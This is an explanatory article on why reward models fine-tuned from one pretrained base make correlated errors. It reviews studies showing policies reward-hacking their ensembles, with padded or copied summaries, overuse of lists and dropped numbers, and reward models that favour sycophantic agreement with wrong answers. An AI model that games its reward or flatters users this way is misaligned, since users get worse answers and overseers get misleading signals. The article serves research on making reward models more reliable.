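# Correlated errors among reward models fine-tuned from a shared pretrained base

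## What is a reward model ensemble, and why might its members make the same mistakes?

A reward model is a neural network that takes a prompt and a response and returns one number, an estimate of how highly a human rater would judge the response. Companies that build chatbots rely on reward models because human judgement is slow and costly. People compare a limited number of responses, and the reward model learns to predict their choices so that it can score any number of new responses. A reward model ensemble consists of several such models, often five, whose scores the developer combines into one.

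Using several reward models can limit the effect of one model's mistakes. If one of five members gives a bad response a high score and the other four do not, the merged score can stay low. This works only when the members make mistakes on different responses. There is good reason to doubt that they do, because many ensembles consist of copies of one pretrained language model, each fine-tuned on the same human comparisons.

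### How a reward model is made

Scoring a response requires some grasp of language, so developers start a reward model from a base model, a language model that has already learned to predict the next word over a very large body of text. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), an early version of the method, the reward model began as a random linear function of the language model's final embedding, the list of numbers with which the network represents the text it has just processed. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2024), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, built theirs from Pythia, a public family of language models. They replaced the unembedding layer, which turns the embedding into a probability for every possible next word, with a "scalar head", a layer that outputs a single number. The head started with random weights, and all the other weights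 came from the language model.

Fine-tuning then adjusts these weights on preference data. Each example contains a prompt, two responses, and a label showing which response a person preferred. Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, released more than 64,000 such comparisons between summaries of Reddit posts. Even carefully collected labels are noisy. On a subset of these comparisons, the hired labellers agreed with the researchers 77% of the time, and the researchers agreed with each other 73% of the time.

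To learn from a label, the model needs a rule that connects scores to choices. The standard one is the Bradley-Terry model. Write r(x, y) for the score of response y to prompt x. The probability that a rater prefers y2 to y1 is then

σ(r(x, y2) − r(x, y1)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)).

Suppose y2 scores 1.5 and y1 scores 0.5. The difference is 1, and σ(1) is about 0.73, so the model predicts that 73% of raters would choose y2. If the rater chose y2, the training loss for the pair is −log 0.73, or about 0.31. If the rater chose y1, the loss is about 1.31, and the update pulls the two scores towards each other. Scores of 101.5 and 100.5 would give the same prediction and loss because only the difference matters, which makes it harder to combine several models.

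### Optimising against the score

The policy is the language model whose outputs a developer wants to improve. The simplest way to improve them is best-of-n sampling, in which the policy writes n responses to a prompt and the system returns the one with the highest score. This leaves the policy's weights unchanged but shifts the distribution of the responses returned. Researchers quantify the shift with the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how much one probability distribution differs from another. For best-of-n, it is about log n − (n−1)/n, which is 1.8 for n = 16 and 5.9 for n = 1,000.

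Reinforcement learning changes the policy itself. An algorithm, usually proximal policy optimisation (PPO), adjusts the policy's weights in small steps so that high-scoring responses become more likely. Stiennon and colleagues did not train on the bare score but on

r(x, y) − β log[π(y|x) / π₀(y|x)],

where π is the policy in training, π₀ is the policy before reinforcement learning and β sets the strength of the penalty. A response that has become ten times more likely than it was at the start pays a fee of 2.3β. On average the fee equals β times the KL divergence, hence the name KL penalty. It discourages the policy from collapsing onto a single kind of answer, and it keeps the outputs close to the sort of text on which the reward model trained.

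Optimising against a reward model leads to text unlike anything in its preference data, where its scores are least reliable. Best-of-n sampling selects outliers, such as the top response out of 64, and ordinary comparison data contains few of them. Reinforcement learning moves further from that data, because each step starts where the last one ended. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) found in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* that without a penalty, the KL divergence from the initial policy grows roughly with the square of the number of steps. The preference data may also differ from the policy's output from the start. For the dialogue data used in *Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues, 2023), a 52-billion-parameter model wrote the responses, while a different model served as the policy.

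### Reward hacking and overoptimisation

Reward hacking occurs when optimising an imperfect stand-in for what people want (a "proxy") leads to poor results by the true standard. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) illustrates this with a cleaning robot. The owner values three rooms equally, but the robot earns reward only for cleaning the attic. It therefore earns more by cleaning the attic alone than by cleaning the bedroom and kitchen, although the owner would prefer to have those two rooms cleaned. The paper formally defines a proxy as hackable if it ranks some pair of policies in the opposite order from the true reward.

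Skalse and colleagues prove that, over the set of all stochastic policies, a proxy passes this test only if the proxy or the true reward is constant. By this standard practically every learned reward model is hackable, so what matters is how soon and how badly it is hacked. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) argues for a narrower definition of hacking, in which the proxy must have been reasonable to begin with and the true reward must fall below a stated threshold.

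The problem can be measured as overoptimisation, in which continued optimisation keeps raising the proxy score while true quality rises for a time and then falls. To avoid paying for large numbers of human labels, Gao and colleagues used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human raters. They called its scores the "gold" reward and trained smaller proxies, from 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on its choices. With d as the square root of the KL divergence, the gold reward under best-of-n followed d(α − βd), which rises until d = α/2β and then falls. (Here β is a fitted constant, not the penalty weight above.) They fitted the formula on data up to n = 1,000 and then tested its predictions at n = 60,000. Reinforcement learning also made the gold reward rise and then fall, but along a slightly different curve.

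Part of the mechanism is selection. Suppose a score equals true quality plus independent noise, both normally distributed with equal variance. Picking the highest scores then selects for noise as much as for quality, so half of the apparent gain is illusory. As Gao and colleagues point out, noise of this kind can reduce the gain but cannot lower true quality, which did fall in their experiments. The cause must have been something more systematic than independent noise, or at least noise with a different distribution.

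More data pushes the peak further out, though slowly. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, derive a limit on the achievable gain that grows as the square root of either the KL divergence or the logarithm of the number of comparisons, whichever is smaller. They tested the dependence on data using Qwen3 base models and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. Their formula fits far better than linear or square-root growth in the number of comparisons. For the smallest model it is hard to distinguish from a plain logarithm (R² of 0.992 against 0.990), but both imply slow gains from more data. Going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 multiplies the square root of the logarithm by only 1.4.

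In Gao and colleagues' runs, a heavier KL penalty worked like stopping early. It did not measurably improve gold reward at a given distance from the starting policy, though they warn that this could depend on their settings. With a large enough penalty, Coste and colleagues stopped the decline in gold reward for a single reward model, but this significantly reduced performance.

### Combining several reward models

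A reward model ensemble merges the scores of several reward models. A response that gets an undeserved high score from one member has exploited some quirk of that member. If the members' quirks are independent, the others will score the response lower, so a policy trained to maximize the merged score has to find responses that all the members score highly, and those are more likely to be good.

There are four common ways to merge the scores.

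- The mean is the plain average of the members' scores.
- The median is the middle score, so one wild value hardly moves it.
- The minimum is the lowest score, so a response must do well with every member.
- The mean minus the standard deviation marks a response down when the members disagree about it.

Coste and colleagues subtract a weighted variance instead of the standard deviation, for the same purpose. They point out that the mean is not a cautious rule, since a single large overestimate still raises it, whereas the minimum is safe as long as at least one member does not overestimate. But under the minimum, one needlessly harsh member can lower the scores of good responses. Eisenstein and colleagues compared all four rules and found small differences, with the mean usually best or close to it.

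Taking the minimum, median or standard deviation of the members' scores only makes sense if the scores are on one scale, and Bradley-Terry training does not put them there. Only differences within a pair affect the loss, so adding a constant to all of a model's scores for one prompt, and a different constant for the next, does not change its fit to the data. Suppose member A gives response X a score of 3 and response Y a score of 1, while member B gives them −6 and −5. The minimum is −6 for X and −5 for Y, so Y wins. Member A has no influence on the outcome, only because B's scores happen to be lower. If we centre each member's pair of scores on zero, A gives 1 and −1, B gives −0.5 and 0.5, the minimum is −0.5 for X and −1 for Y, and X wins. The constants also distort the median in the same way, and the standard deviation counts differences between the constants as disagreement about the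 responses.

Eisenstein and colleagues fix this during training by adding a small penalty, with a weight of 0.01, on the square of the sum of the two scores in each pair. The penalty pulls the average of each pair towards zero and barely worsens the fit. *RewardUQ* (2026), which compares methods for estimating how uncertain a reward model is, describes this centring as a crucial step that practitioners often overlook. Gao and colleagues shifted all of a model's scores by one overall average to compare their models, which removes a global offset but not one that varies from prompt to prompt. Reward models trained on absolute labels, such as whether a summary is factually correct, do not have this problem.

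### Shared and member-specific error

An ensemble can fail even when its members' scores are on one scale. Eisenstein and colleagues show this with two real replies scored by reward models trained on dialogue data. One reply goes off topic, and a single member wrongly gives it a positive score. The other is long-winded and does not answer the user, and every member gives it a positive score.

Invented numbers make the difference easier to see. Suppose a prompt has three candidate replies and an ensemble has five members.

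| Reply | True quality | Members' scores | Mean | Median | Minimum | Mean minus std. dev. |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sound answer | 0.4 | 0.5, 0.3, 0.4, 0.4, 0.4 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.34 |
| Off-topic answer | 0.0 | 2.5, 0.2, 0.1, 0.0, −0.3 | 0.50 | 0.10 | −0.30 | −0.51 |
| Long-winded non-answer | 0.0 | 1.4, 1.6, 1.5, 1.5, 1.5 | 1.50 | 1.50 | 1.40 | 1.44 |

Three of the rules choose the sound answer over the off-topic one, and the mean only just fails to. The long-winded reply beats both under every rule. Its five errors have a common part of about 1.5, plus differences of 0.1 either way. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (Afrin and Shihab, 2026) models a member's score as the true quality, plus an offset for the prompt, plus an error that depends on the response. Part of that error may be common to all members. Averaging shrinks the member-specific part but leaves the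 shared part unchanged, so the members can agree on a score that is wrong. How much an ensemble gains therefore depends on how strongly its members' errors correlate.

The most obvious possible cause of shared errors is the base weights that the members have in common. Coste and colleagues' ensemble members differed only in the random starting weights of the head and the order of the training examples, an arrangement known as a finetune ensemble. This arrangement is popular because fine-tuning another copy of an existing model takes much less compute than pretraining a new one. *RewardUQ* lists several ensembles that share even more, with members that are just small heads or lightweight adapters on top of one pretrained network. Eisenstein and colleagues mention that Gleave and Irving, who got negative results from reward model ensembles in 2022, already suspected that the shared pretrained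 model was the cause.

Reward models can still make the same mistakes when each is fine-tuned from a separately pretrained base model. Eisenstein and colleagues pretrained five T5 language models from scratch at each of three sizes, changing only the random seed, which sets the initial weights and the sample of text each model trains on. Reward models fine-tuned from different pretraining runs agreed less with one another than those from the same run. But the members of such a pretrain ensemble still shared an architecture and a pretraining corpus of web pages. They also learned from the same preference data, so they could all pick up any accidental pattern in the comparisons, such as a tendency for the better answer to be longer.

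Reward models can share errors that come from the annotators. Stiennon and colleagues report that labellers in the 2019 summarisation work liked summaries that copied passages from the source, and often disagreed with the researchers about quality. Training on those labels would have pushed every reward model towards rewarding copying, whichever base model it came from.

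## How closely do reward models from one pretrained checkpoint agree?

The members of an ensemble usually share a base model, preference data and annotators, so their agreement can't be attributed to any one of the three. To isolate the effect of the base model, researchers have to pretrain it several times while holding everything else fixed. Eisenstein and colleagues did this in a study first posted in December 2023, which is still the most direct evidence on how much a shared checkpoint matters.

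### Twenty-five reward models per task

Eisenstein and colleagues pretrained 15 T5 models, using five random seeds at each of three sizes: T5-base (220 million parameters), T5-large (770 million) and T5-XL (3 billion). T5 is a family of Google language models that learn by filling in passages removed from a text. They trained the models on C4, a large collection of web pages. No run got through all of it, so each seed saw a different sample.

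They then fine-tuned each of these models five times on each of three tasks, changing only the fine-tuning seed.

- TL;DR uses human comparisons between summaries of Reddit posts.
- Helpfulness uses comparisons between replies from a dialogue assistant. Half of a set of 44,000 examples went to the reward models and the other half to the policy.
- XSum/NLI asks whether a summary of a news article is consistent with the article. Here the reward models learn from labels on single examples and not from comparisons.

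Five base models with five fine-tuning runs each make 25 reward models for every task and size. Each reward model shares its base with four of the others and has a different base from the remaining twenty.

The 25 models look interchangeable on held-out data. For the two preference tasks, accuracy is the share of held-out comparisons in which a model gives the response people preferred the higher score. The table shows the mean and standard deviation across the 25 models, in per cent.

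| Size | TL;DR | Helpfulness | XSum/NLI |
|---|---|---|---|
| T5-base | 65.8 ± 0.3 | 66.7 ± 0.7 | 86.7 ± 0.9 |
| T5-large | 69.3 ± 0.7 | 68.5 ± 0.4 | 88.3 ± 1.2 |
| T5-XL | 71.4 ± 0.8 | 69.2 ± 0.6 | 91.3 ± 0.5 |

Eisenstein and colleagues argue that the XL models behave differently from one another when they score a policy's outputs, though these figures alone give no reason to expect it. They call this underspecification, meaning that many models fit the training data equally well but diverge on new inputs.

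Equally accurate models can still disagree, though. Two models that each get 71.4% of comparisons right would disagree on 57% of them if they never made a mistake on the same pair. The accuracy figures therefore cannot show that the models agreed on familiar data and began to disagree only on the policy's outputs.

### Scoring the winner of best-of-n

In the main test, one reward model picks the best of n responses and the others score it. For each n, the test averages the scores over prompts and models, separately for the model that picked the response, models with the same base, and models with other bases. The results for TL;DR at the XL size follow, along with how often two models picked the same response.

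| n | Score from the choosing model | Score from same-base models | Score from different-base models | Same winner, same base | Same winner, different bases |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.673 | 0.673 | 0.673 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| 2 | 1.309 | 1.245 | 1.159 | 0.859 | 0.781 |
| 4 | 1.780 | 1.663 | 1.513 | 0.743 | 0.618 |
| 8 | 2.157 | 2.001 | 1.806 | 0.655 | 0.503 |
| 16 | 2.449 | 2.256 | 2.023 | 0.567 | 0.400 |
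| 32 | 2.686 | 2.463 | 2.203 | 0.497 | 0.323 |
| 64 | 2.881 | 2.631 | 2.349 | 0.433 | 0.262 |

At n = 64, the chosen candidate scores 2.881 under the model that chose it, 2.631 under models with the same base and 2.349 under models with other bases. At n = 1 there is only one candidate, so the three scores are equal.

It helps to split a model's score for a response into three parts:

score = c + b + f.

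Here c is common to all 25 models, b is common to models with the same base, and f is specific to one model. c contains the response's true quality and any error that all 25 models share. The three parts are assumed to vary independently. Picking the highest score favours responses for which all three happen to be high. Models with the same base have the same b but a different f, so the drop from 2.881 to 2.631 measures how much f contributed to the winner's score. Models with other bases also have a different b, so the further drop to 2.349 measures b's contribution.

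The choosing model's score is thus inflated by 0.532 relative to models with other bases. Models with the same base share 0.282 of this inflation, or about 53%. Averaging an ensemble of finetunes from that base can remove much of the remaining 0.250, but not the 0.282 that all its members share.

The inflation grows with n, from 0.150 at n = 2 to 0.532 at n = 64. At n = 64, selection raises the winner's score by 2.208 as scored by the choosing model and by 1.676 as scored by models with other bases. The increase under models with other bases is 76% of the increase under the choosing model at every n in the table. For models with the same base, it is between 89% and 90%.

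This pattern is what we would expect if two models' scores for the responses to a prompt were jointly normal with equal spread. The fraction would then equal the correlation between their scores, about 0.76 for different bases and 0.9 for the same base. A normal distribution also predicts how often two models with correlation ρ should choose the same winner out of two responses: 1/2 + arcsin(ρ)/π, or 78% and 86%. The observed rates are 78% and 86%. (These are correlations between scores, which include agreement about real quality. Correlations between errors can be much lower.)

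So agreement among these models does not seem to break down suddenly as n rises to 64 in best-of-n sampling. They already disagree when comparing two responses, and a larger n gives the policy more chances to exploit that disagreement.

### The effect of model size

The paper's appendix gives the same scores for the other sizes and for Helpfulness, where n went up to 32. The last column shows how much of the inflation also appears in the scores of same-base models.

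| Task | Size | Choosing model | Same base | Different bases | Inflation | Part shared within a base |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TL;DR, n = 64 | T5-base | 1.991 | 1.914 | 1.708 | 0.283 | 0.206 (73%) |
| | T5-large | 2.907 | 2.744 | 2.348 | 0.559 | 0.396 (71%) |
| | T5-XL | 2.881 | 2.631 | 2.349 | 0.532 | 0.282 (53%) |
| Helpfulness, n = 32 | T5-base | 2.267 | 2.139 | 1.910 | 0.357 | 0.229 (64%) |
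| | T5-large | 2.291 | 2.134 | 1.962 | 0.329 | 0.172 (52%) |
| | T5-XL | 2.293 | 2.097 | 1.963 | 0.330 | 0.134 (41%) |

The shared percentage falls with size on both tasks, but on TL;DR the inflation is nearly twice as large at the XL size as at the smallest, and on Helpfulness it barely changes. The part shared within a base falls steadily on Helpfulness, but on TL;DR it rises and then falls, ending higher than at the smallest size. The table therefore does not show that the problem goes away as models grow, or that a large enough base model could safely supply a whole ensemble.

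The part specific to one fine-tuning run grows steadily with model size, from 0.077 to 0.163 to 0.250 on TL;DR and from 0.128 to 0.157 to 0.196 on Helpfulness. Larger models seem to depend more on the fine-tuning seed, and this accounts for much of the fall in the percentage. Eisenstein and colleagues used one learning rate for all three sizes on these tasks, which could explain some of it.

Three sizes are also very few to extrapolate from. Each size has only five pretraining runs, and the appendix gives no error bars for these scores. The 25 reward models at each size add little precision to the comparison between bases, because they all come from those five runs.

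### How often two models choose the same response

On TL;DR at the XL size, two reward models with the same base choose the same winner out of 64 responses 43.3% of the time, compared with 26.2% for models with different bases. Both rates are far above the 1.6% expected by chance, but even two models with the same base usually return different answers to the user.

The same-base rate falls with model size, from 58.9% for T5-base to 54.6% for T5-large and 43.3% for T5-XL, which is consistent with the fine-tuning seed having more influence in larger models. The different-base rate is nearly the same for T5-large and T5-XL. On Helpfulness, with 32 responses, the T5-XL rates are 46.6% for the same base and 34.5% for different bases.

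When several of the 64 summaries are good and have nearly equal scores, a tiny difference between two models is enough to change which comes first, and the user may lose nothing. The drop in the winner's score is better evidence of a problem, because it measures how much the choice depended on one model's scoring.

### Agreement during reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning keeps changing the responses that the reward models score. For TL;DR, Eisenstein and colleagues sampled five summaries per validation prompt every 2,000 training steps and had pairs of reward models rank them. They compared the rankings using Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 when two rankings match, 0 when they are unrelated and −1 when one reverses the other.

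The average correlation fell during training, particularly when a weak KL penalty let the policy move far from its starting point. It was also substantially lower between models with different bases than between models with the same base. Eisenstein and colleagues conclude that the policy becomes tuned to the reward model that trains it, so other reward models increasingly disagree about its outputs.

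That is probably right, but a second effect could contribute to the fall. A policy trained under a weak penalty can end up producing one kind of answer. Its five summaries would then be similar, and two reward models could rank them differently because of trivial details. This would lower the rank correlation even if the reward models had not become any worse at scoring summaries. It would not explain the gap between same-base and different-base pairs, because both kinds of pair ranked summaries from the same policies.

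### Why the true inflation is probably larger

Models with different bases still share an architecture, a source of pretraining text and the preference data. Any error these cause is part of c, the component common to all 25 models, so comparing bases cannot detect it. The score of 2.349 that models with other bases give the TL;DR winner is therefore probably too high as well.

Eisenstein and colleagues saw signs of this in their own evaluation. They judged the trained policies with a larger T5 model fine-tuned on the same preference data, but worried that its errors might correlate with those of the smaller models. So they also used PaLM 2, a Google language model that had not been trained on that data, to compare responses. PaLM 2's comparisons showed more reward hacking after reinforcement learning than the T5 model's scores did.

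The 53% is also too low if every model overstates the winner. For example, if all 25 models overstated it by a further 0.3 (an invented figure), the choosing model's total overstatement would be 0.832 and that of the same-base models would be 0.582, or 70% as much. Any positive error common to all the models raises the percentage in this way, so the measured 53% is best read as a rough lower limit on the share of the overstatement that a finetune ensemble of these models would keep.

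The models are also small and old by current standards. The largest has 3 billion parameters, and T5 learned by filling in gaps in text, while the base models behind most chatbots learn to predict the next word. The experiment did not test whether a much larger model, pretrained twice on trillions of words, would produce reward models that differ as much.

### No direct repetition on newer models

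There appears to be no published repetition of this experiment on models from 2025 or 2026. Several newer studies touch on parts of it.

The nearest study is *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026), which concerns language model judges. These choose the better of two responses instead of giving a scalar score as a reward model does. It includes two judges fine-tuned from Qwen, Alibaba's open model family, that differ only in their training seed. The correlation between their errors, measured against reference labels, was 0.36 to 0.39, compared with an average of 0.24 between different models. This is in the same direction as the T5 results.

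Judges with identical weights but different prompts do not always make more correlated errors than judges built on different models. Hossain and colleagues gave each of five untuned models two different prompts, producing a pair of judges from each model. On RewardBench, a set of labelled response pairs, the error correlation was 0.078 lower for these same-model pairs than for pairs built on different models. On UltraFeedback, another such set, it was 0.19 higher.

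Reward models that share a base can still score the same response differently. In *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment*, Banerjee, Saha and Gopalan (2025) partly trained one reward model from Gemma-2B-IT, a small open Google model. They then froze its pretrained network and trained ten scalar heads on top, with 20,480 adjustable weights in all. The variance of the ten heads' scores for the same response was roughly 3 to 14. The gap between the preferred and the rejected response also varied from head to head, so the heads differed by more than constant offsets.

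These variances are hard to interpret without knowing how much each head's scores vary across responses. Some of the variation may also come from the heads' random starting weights, since this stage of training lasted only half a pass through the data. Banerjee and colleagues did not compare heads on different bases, so their figures don't show whether ten separately pretrained models would have disagreed more. Afrin and Shihab's audit doesn't show this either, because both of its two-member panels came from the DeBERTa family. Afrin and Shihab explicitly draw no conclusion about panels from the same family versus different ones.

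Repeating the T5 experiment would take less compute now than in 2023, because the pretraining is already done for some models. Eisenstein and colleagues released all 15 of their pretrained T5 checkpoints. *PolyPythias* (2025) adds 45 pretraining runs to the Pythia models, the family from which Coste and colleagues built their ensembles. There are now ten seeds at each of five sizes, twice as many per size as in the T5 experiment, and the Pythia models learned by next-word prediction. The analyses in *PolyPythias* suggest that language modelling is largely stable across seeds, with some exceptions. But the T5 reward models also looked stable on held-out data, so someone would have to fine-tune the Pythia models on preferences and test them with best-of-n to find out whether their reward models agree.

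## Which mistakes do all members share?

Comparing reward models from different base models, as the T5 experiment did, cannot reveal an error that all 25 of them make. Eisenstein and colleagues looked for such errors by reading the outputs of policies trained with reinforcement learning. They found five habits that distinguished these outputs from both the starting policy's responses and the human-labelled ones. Combining five reward models, each fine-tuned from a separately pretrained T5-large, prevented none of these habits.

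### Five habits that survived a pretrain ensemble

Eisenstein and colleagues tracked one statistic for each habit during training, both for a policy trained on the ensemble's mean score and for policies trained on each member alone. Where the reward models had learned from human comparisons, the researchers also computed the statistic for the preferred and rejected responses in held-out data.

| Task | Habit | Policy trained on the ensemble | Preference data |
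|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | Answering with a list | About 50% of replies | About 8% of both preferred and rejected replies |
| TL;DR | Longer summaries | Length doubles | Preferred summaries slightly longer |
| TL;DR | Copying from the post | Longest passage shared with the post doubles | Preferred summaries copy slightly more |
| XSum/NLI | Shorter summaries | Length falls rapidly | No comparisons |
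| XSum/NLI | Leaving out numbers | Share of numerical tokens falls rapidly | No comparisons |

On TL;DR, raters slightly preferred longer summaries and more copying, and the policies went far beyond anything in the data on both. The two habits may partly overlap, because a summary that grows by pasting in more of the post also shares a longer passage with it. Summary length and the length of the shared passage both doubled, so the policies did not necessarily copy a larger share of each summary.

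The list habit is harder to trace. A text-matching rule found lists equally often in preferred and rejected replies, so nothing obvious in the data explains why the reward models would score them highly. Yet the share of replies with lists rose to about half for policies trained against the ensemble and against three of its five members. Eisenstein and colleagues write that all members agree on these habits, which may be slightly too strong for lists, since policies trained against the other two members used them less.

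The failures on XSum/NLI are of a different kind. These reward models learned to judge whether one text follows from another, and a summary that leaves out dates and sums has fewer claims to get wrong, so they may well have scored such summaries correctly. But factual consistency is a poor proxy for summary quality, and adding more models trained on the same target cannot change that. Ensembles helped little on this task, and pretrain ensembles did about as well as finetune ensembles.

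### How a policy exploits every member at once

At the start of training, perhaps one Helpfulness reply in twelve is a list. If every member gives lists a small bonus, lists get a slightly higher combined score, and the update makes them a little more likely. The next batch contains more lists, which get the same bonus because the reward models stay fixed while the policy changes. The members' scores do not spread apart, so a penalty on disagreement does not discourage lists, and only the KL penalty counteracts the shift.

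A very small reward bonus for lists can make them much more common. The policy that maximises the score minus β times the KL divergence multiplies each response's starting probability by e^(r/β), where r is the response's score, and then rescales the probabilities to sum to one. A list bonus of b therefore multiplies the odds of a list by e^(b/β). In the Helpfulness run, β was 0.05. Raising the share of lists from 8% to 50% multiplies the odds by 11.5, which takes a bonus of 0.05 × ln 11.5, or about 0.12.

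Under the Bradley-Terry model, a difference of 0.12 means that raters choose the list 53% of the time. Such a slight preference would hardly show in Eisenstein and colleagues' counts. Suppose exactly one reply is a list in 10% of the pairs, and the list wins 53% of those. Lists would then be 0.6 percentage points more common among preferred replies than among rejected ones, say 8.3% against 7.7%, and both are "roughly 8%". The data may therefore have contained a slight preference for lists. The calculation gives only an idea of scale, because real training stops short of this optimum and the bonus may vary between prompts.

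In an invented example, five members give lists bonuses of 0.20, 0.15, 0.12, 0.18 and 0.10 and agree about everything else in the reply. The middle column below shows the share of lists at the optimum, starting from 8%. The last column shows the same share when the fifth member's bonus is −0.10 instead.

| Rule | All five favour lists | One of the five marks lists down |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 64% | 44% |
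| Median | 64% | 64% |
| Mean minus std. dev. | 46% | 8% |
| Minimum | 39% | 1% |

When all five members favour lists, lists become more common under every aggregation rule, though more slowly under the minimum and the mean minus standard deviation. If one member instead disfavours lists, these two rules stop the increase, but the mean and median do not. An ensemble therefore benefits much more from members whose biases point in opposite directions than from members whose biases differ only in strength.

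### The same biases in newer reward models

Developers have put a lot of work into cleaner preference data since the T5 experiment, but the biases persist. Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested five public reward models in *One Bias After Another*. Three belong to the Skywork-Reward-V2 series, which applies one training recipe to different base models (Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3 8B and Qwen3 0.6B). Another, from the Allen Institute for AI (AllenAI), also starts from Llama 3.1 8B. The oldest is a 2023 OpenAssistant model built on DeBERTa.

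| Test | Skywork Llama 8B | Skywork Qwen 8B | Skywork Qwen 0.6B | AllenAI Llama 8B | DeBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length: change in accuracy when the correct answer is padded (points) | −7.5 | −13.9 | −11.8 | −25.0 | +34.2 |
| Hedging: accuracy lost when the correct answer sounds unsure (points) | 27.1 | 23.1 | 30.6 | 22.6 | 9.4 |
| Sycophancy: agreement with a user's wrong answer | 31% | 24% | 43% | 58% | 63% |
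| Position: option favoured in a list of answers | First | First | First | First | Last |
| Style: average size of correlation with a language model's style | 0.11 | 0.09 | 0.12 | 0.08 | 0.10 |

All five models have all five biases, at statistically significant levels. They do not always have them in the same direction, though.

Fein and colleagues tested for length bias on grade-school maths problems by comparing a wrong answer with two correct ones, one concise (about 171 words) and one padded (about 477). DeBERTa scored the concise correct answer above the wrong one half the time, but the padded one 84% of the time. The four newer models were less accurate when the correct answer was padded. Their developers had curated the training data to remove a preference for long answers, and seem to have overcorrected.

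A group containing DeBERTa and the newer models would therefore disagree about padding, as in the last column of the invented example. But DeBERTa is poor at assessing quality. It scored 26.4% on RewardBench 2, a general test of reward models, while the other four scored between 69.8% and 89.4%. Whether length raises or lowers a score also depends on the task. Among replies to the same open-ended prompt, the three Skywork models tended to score longer replies slightly higher (correlations of 0.07 to 0.13). Even if longer replies are better there, these models don't penalise length everywhere.

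All five models are biased against hedged answers. When Fein and colleagues put a phrase such as "I'm not entirely sure" in front of an answer and changed nothing else, correct answers beat wrong ones 22.6 percentage points less often on average. A blunt wrong answer also beat a hedged wrong answer more than half the time in 19 of the 20 combinations of the five models and four question sets. For the Skywork Llama model on maths questions, the hedged version won 0.7% of the time.

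To test sycophancy, Fein and colleagues kept only the questions that a reward model answers correctly when the user offers no opinion, then had the user suggest a wrong answer. The suggestion caused the model to agree with the wrong answer between 24% and 63% of the time.

### A lean towards one model's style

The style test measures whether a response scores higher when it resembles the writing of a particular language model. Fein and colleagues took 4,800 responses that 24 language models wrote to real user prompts, and measured how probable each response was under ten other Llama, Gemma and Qwen models. They subtracted the median for the other nine models from each model's value to remove the effect of text that is likely under every model. They then correlated the result with the reward.

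These correlations between response style and reward average only about 0.1 in size, which corresponds to roughly 1% of the variation in reward ranks, but some are larger. Responses typical of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct scored higher with all five reward models, with correlations from 0.18 (DeBERTa) to 0.37 (Skywork Qwen 0.6B). The style of Qwen3-8B also correlated positively with all five, but more weakly (0.06 to 0.15). None of the other eight styles correlated positively with all five. For example, the style of the older Llama 2 chat models correlated positively with DeBERTa's scores and negatively with those of all three Skywork models.

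Fein and colleagues suggest that reward models pick up the style of the models that wrote much of the public preference data. That cannot be the full explanation for Qwen2.5, because the DeBERTa reward model dates from 2023, before Qwen2.5 was released. Either Qwen2.5 writes like some older model in DeBERTa's training data, or text to which Qwen2.5-7B assigns high probability tends to be better. The correlation does not separate style from quality, so some of this "bias" may reflect real differences in quality.

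### Where reward models and raters part ways

A bias is a mistake only if people would judge differently, which Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) tested in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*. They had GPT-4o rewrite answers to exaggerate one feature, then rewrite the result to remove it, so both versions had been rewritten. Three people judged each of 100 pairs per feature. Four reward models built on Gemma 2 and Llama 3, all trained on an earlier Skywork preference collection, and three commercial chatbots judged the same pairs.

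The reward models chose the longer version 60.1% of the time, against 33.7% for the raters. They chose the version with more jargon 47.5% of the time, against 20.9% for the raters. They chose the vague version about 61% of the time, and for both vagueness and jargon they disagreed with the raters on more than half of the pairs. Some of this gap is noise. Raters agreed with one another only 72% of the time on length, and for vagueness the raters were three of the researchers.

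The reward models chose the structured version 89.5% of the time, and the raters chose it about as often. The models' preference for lists may therefore reflect the raters' preferences rather than a shared mistake, at least when a rater sees one list at a time. But few people would want half of their conversations to be in bullet points, and raters can't express that by comparing two answers.

Bharadwaj and colleagues report averages over the four models, so most of their results do not show how many models have each bias. The exception is the bias toward structured answers. The models chose the structured answer 89.5% of the time on average, so each must have chosen it at least 58% of the time, even if the other three always did.

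In the sycophancy test, the study's reward models chose the flattering version of an answer less often than the raters did. The raters chose it about 50% of the time, and the chatbot judges chose it 75% to 85% of the time. Fein and colleagues tested agreement with a wrong answer, whereas the rewrites in this study changed only how warmly an answer treats the user's opinion, so the two sets of findings are compatible.

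### How far corrections work

Fein and colleagues correct a reward model without retraining it. To remove length bias, they feed the model pairs of padded and concise answers and record its last hidden state, from which the final layer computes the score. The average for padded answers minus the average for concise ones gives a direction p, scaled to length one. For any new response with hidden state h, the corrected model computes its score from

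h − (p·h)p,

which removes whatever part of h lies along p.

Removing bias directions works well on the simpler biases. The AllenAI model's accuracy on padded correct answers rose from 56.2% to 75.5%, and the average penalty for hedging fell to under two points for every model. Position bias shrank in some models but not in others. Removing the length, position and hedging directions together lowered average accuracy on RewardBench 2 only from 70.1% to 69.3%. In a best-of-64 test on maths problems, average accuracy rose from 62.1% to 62.8%, but nearly all of the gain came from DeBERTa.

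The correction worked poorly for sycophancy. On one question set, the Skywork Qwen 8B model's agreement with wrong suggestions fell from 36.5% to 16.0%, but its agreement with correct suggestions on questions it had got wrong fell from 57.0% to 16.8%. The direction for agreeing with the user apparently also carries useful information. Fein and colleagues expect correcting a single direction to fail for style as well.

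The correction can also change the scale of a model's scores. For one of the Skywork models, removing the three directions cut the average gap between good and bad responses from 20.2 to 5.0. In an ensemble that takes a plain mean, this would reduce that model's influence to about a quarter of what it was.

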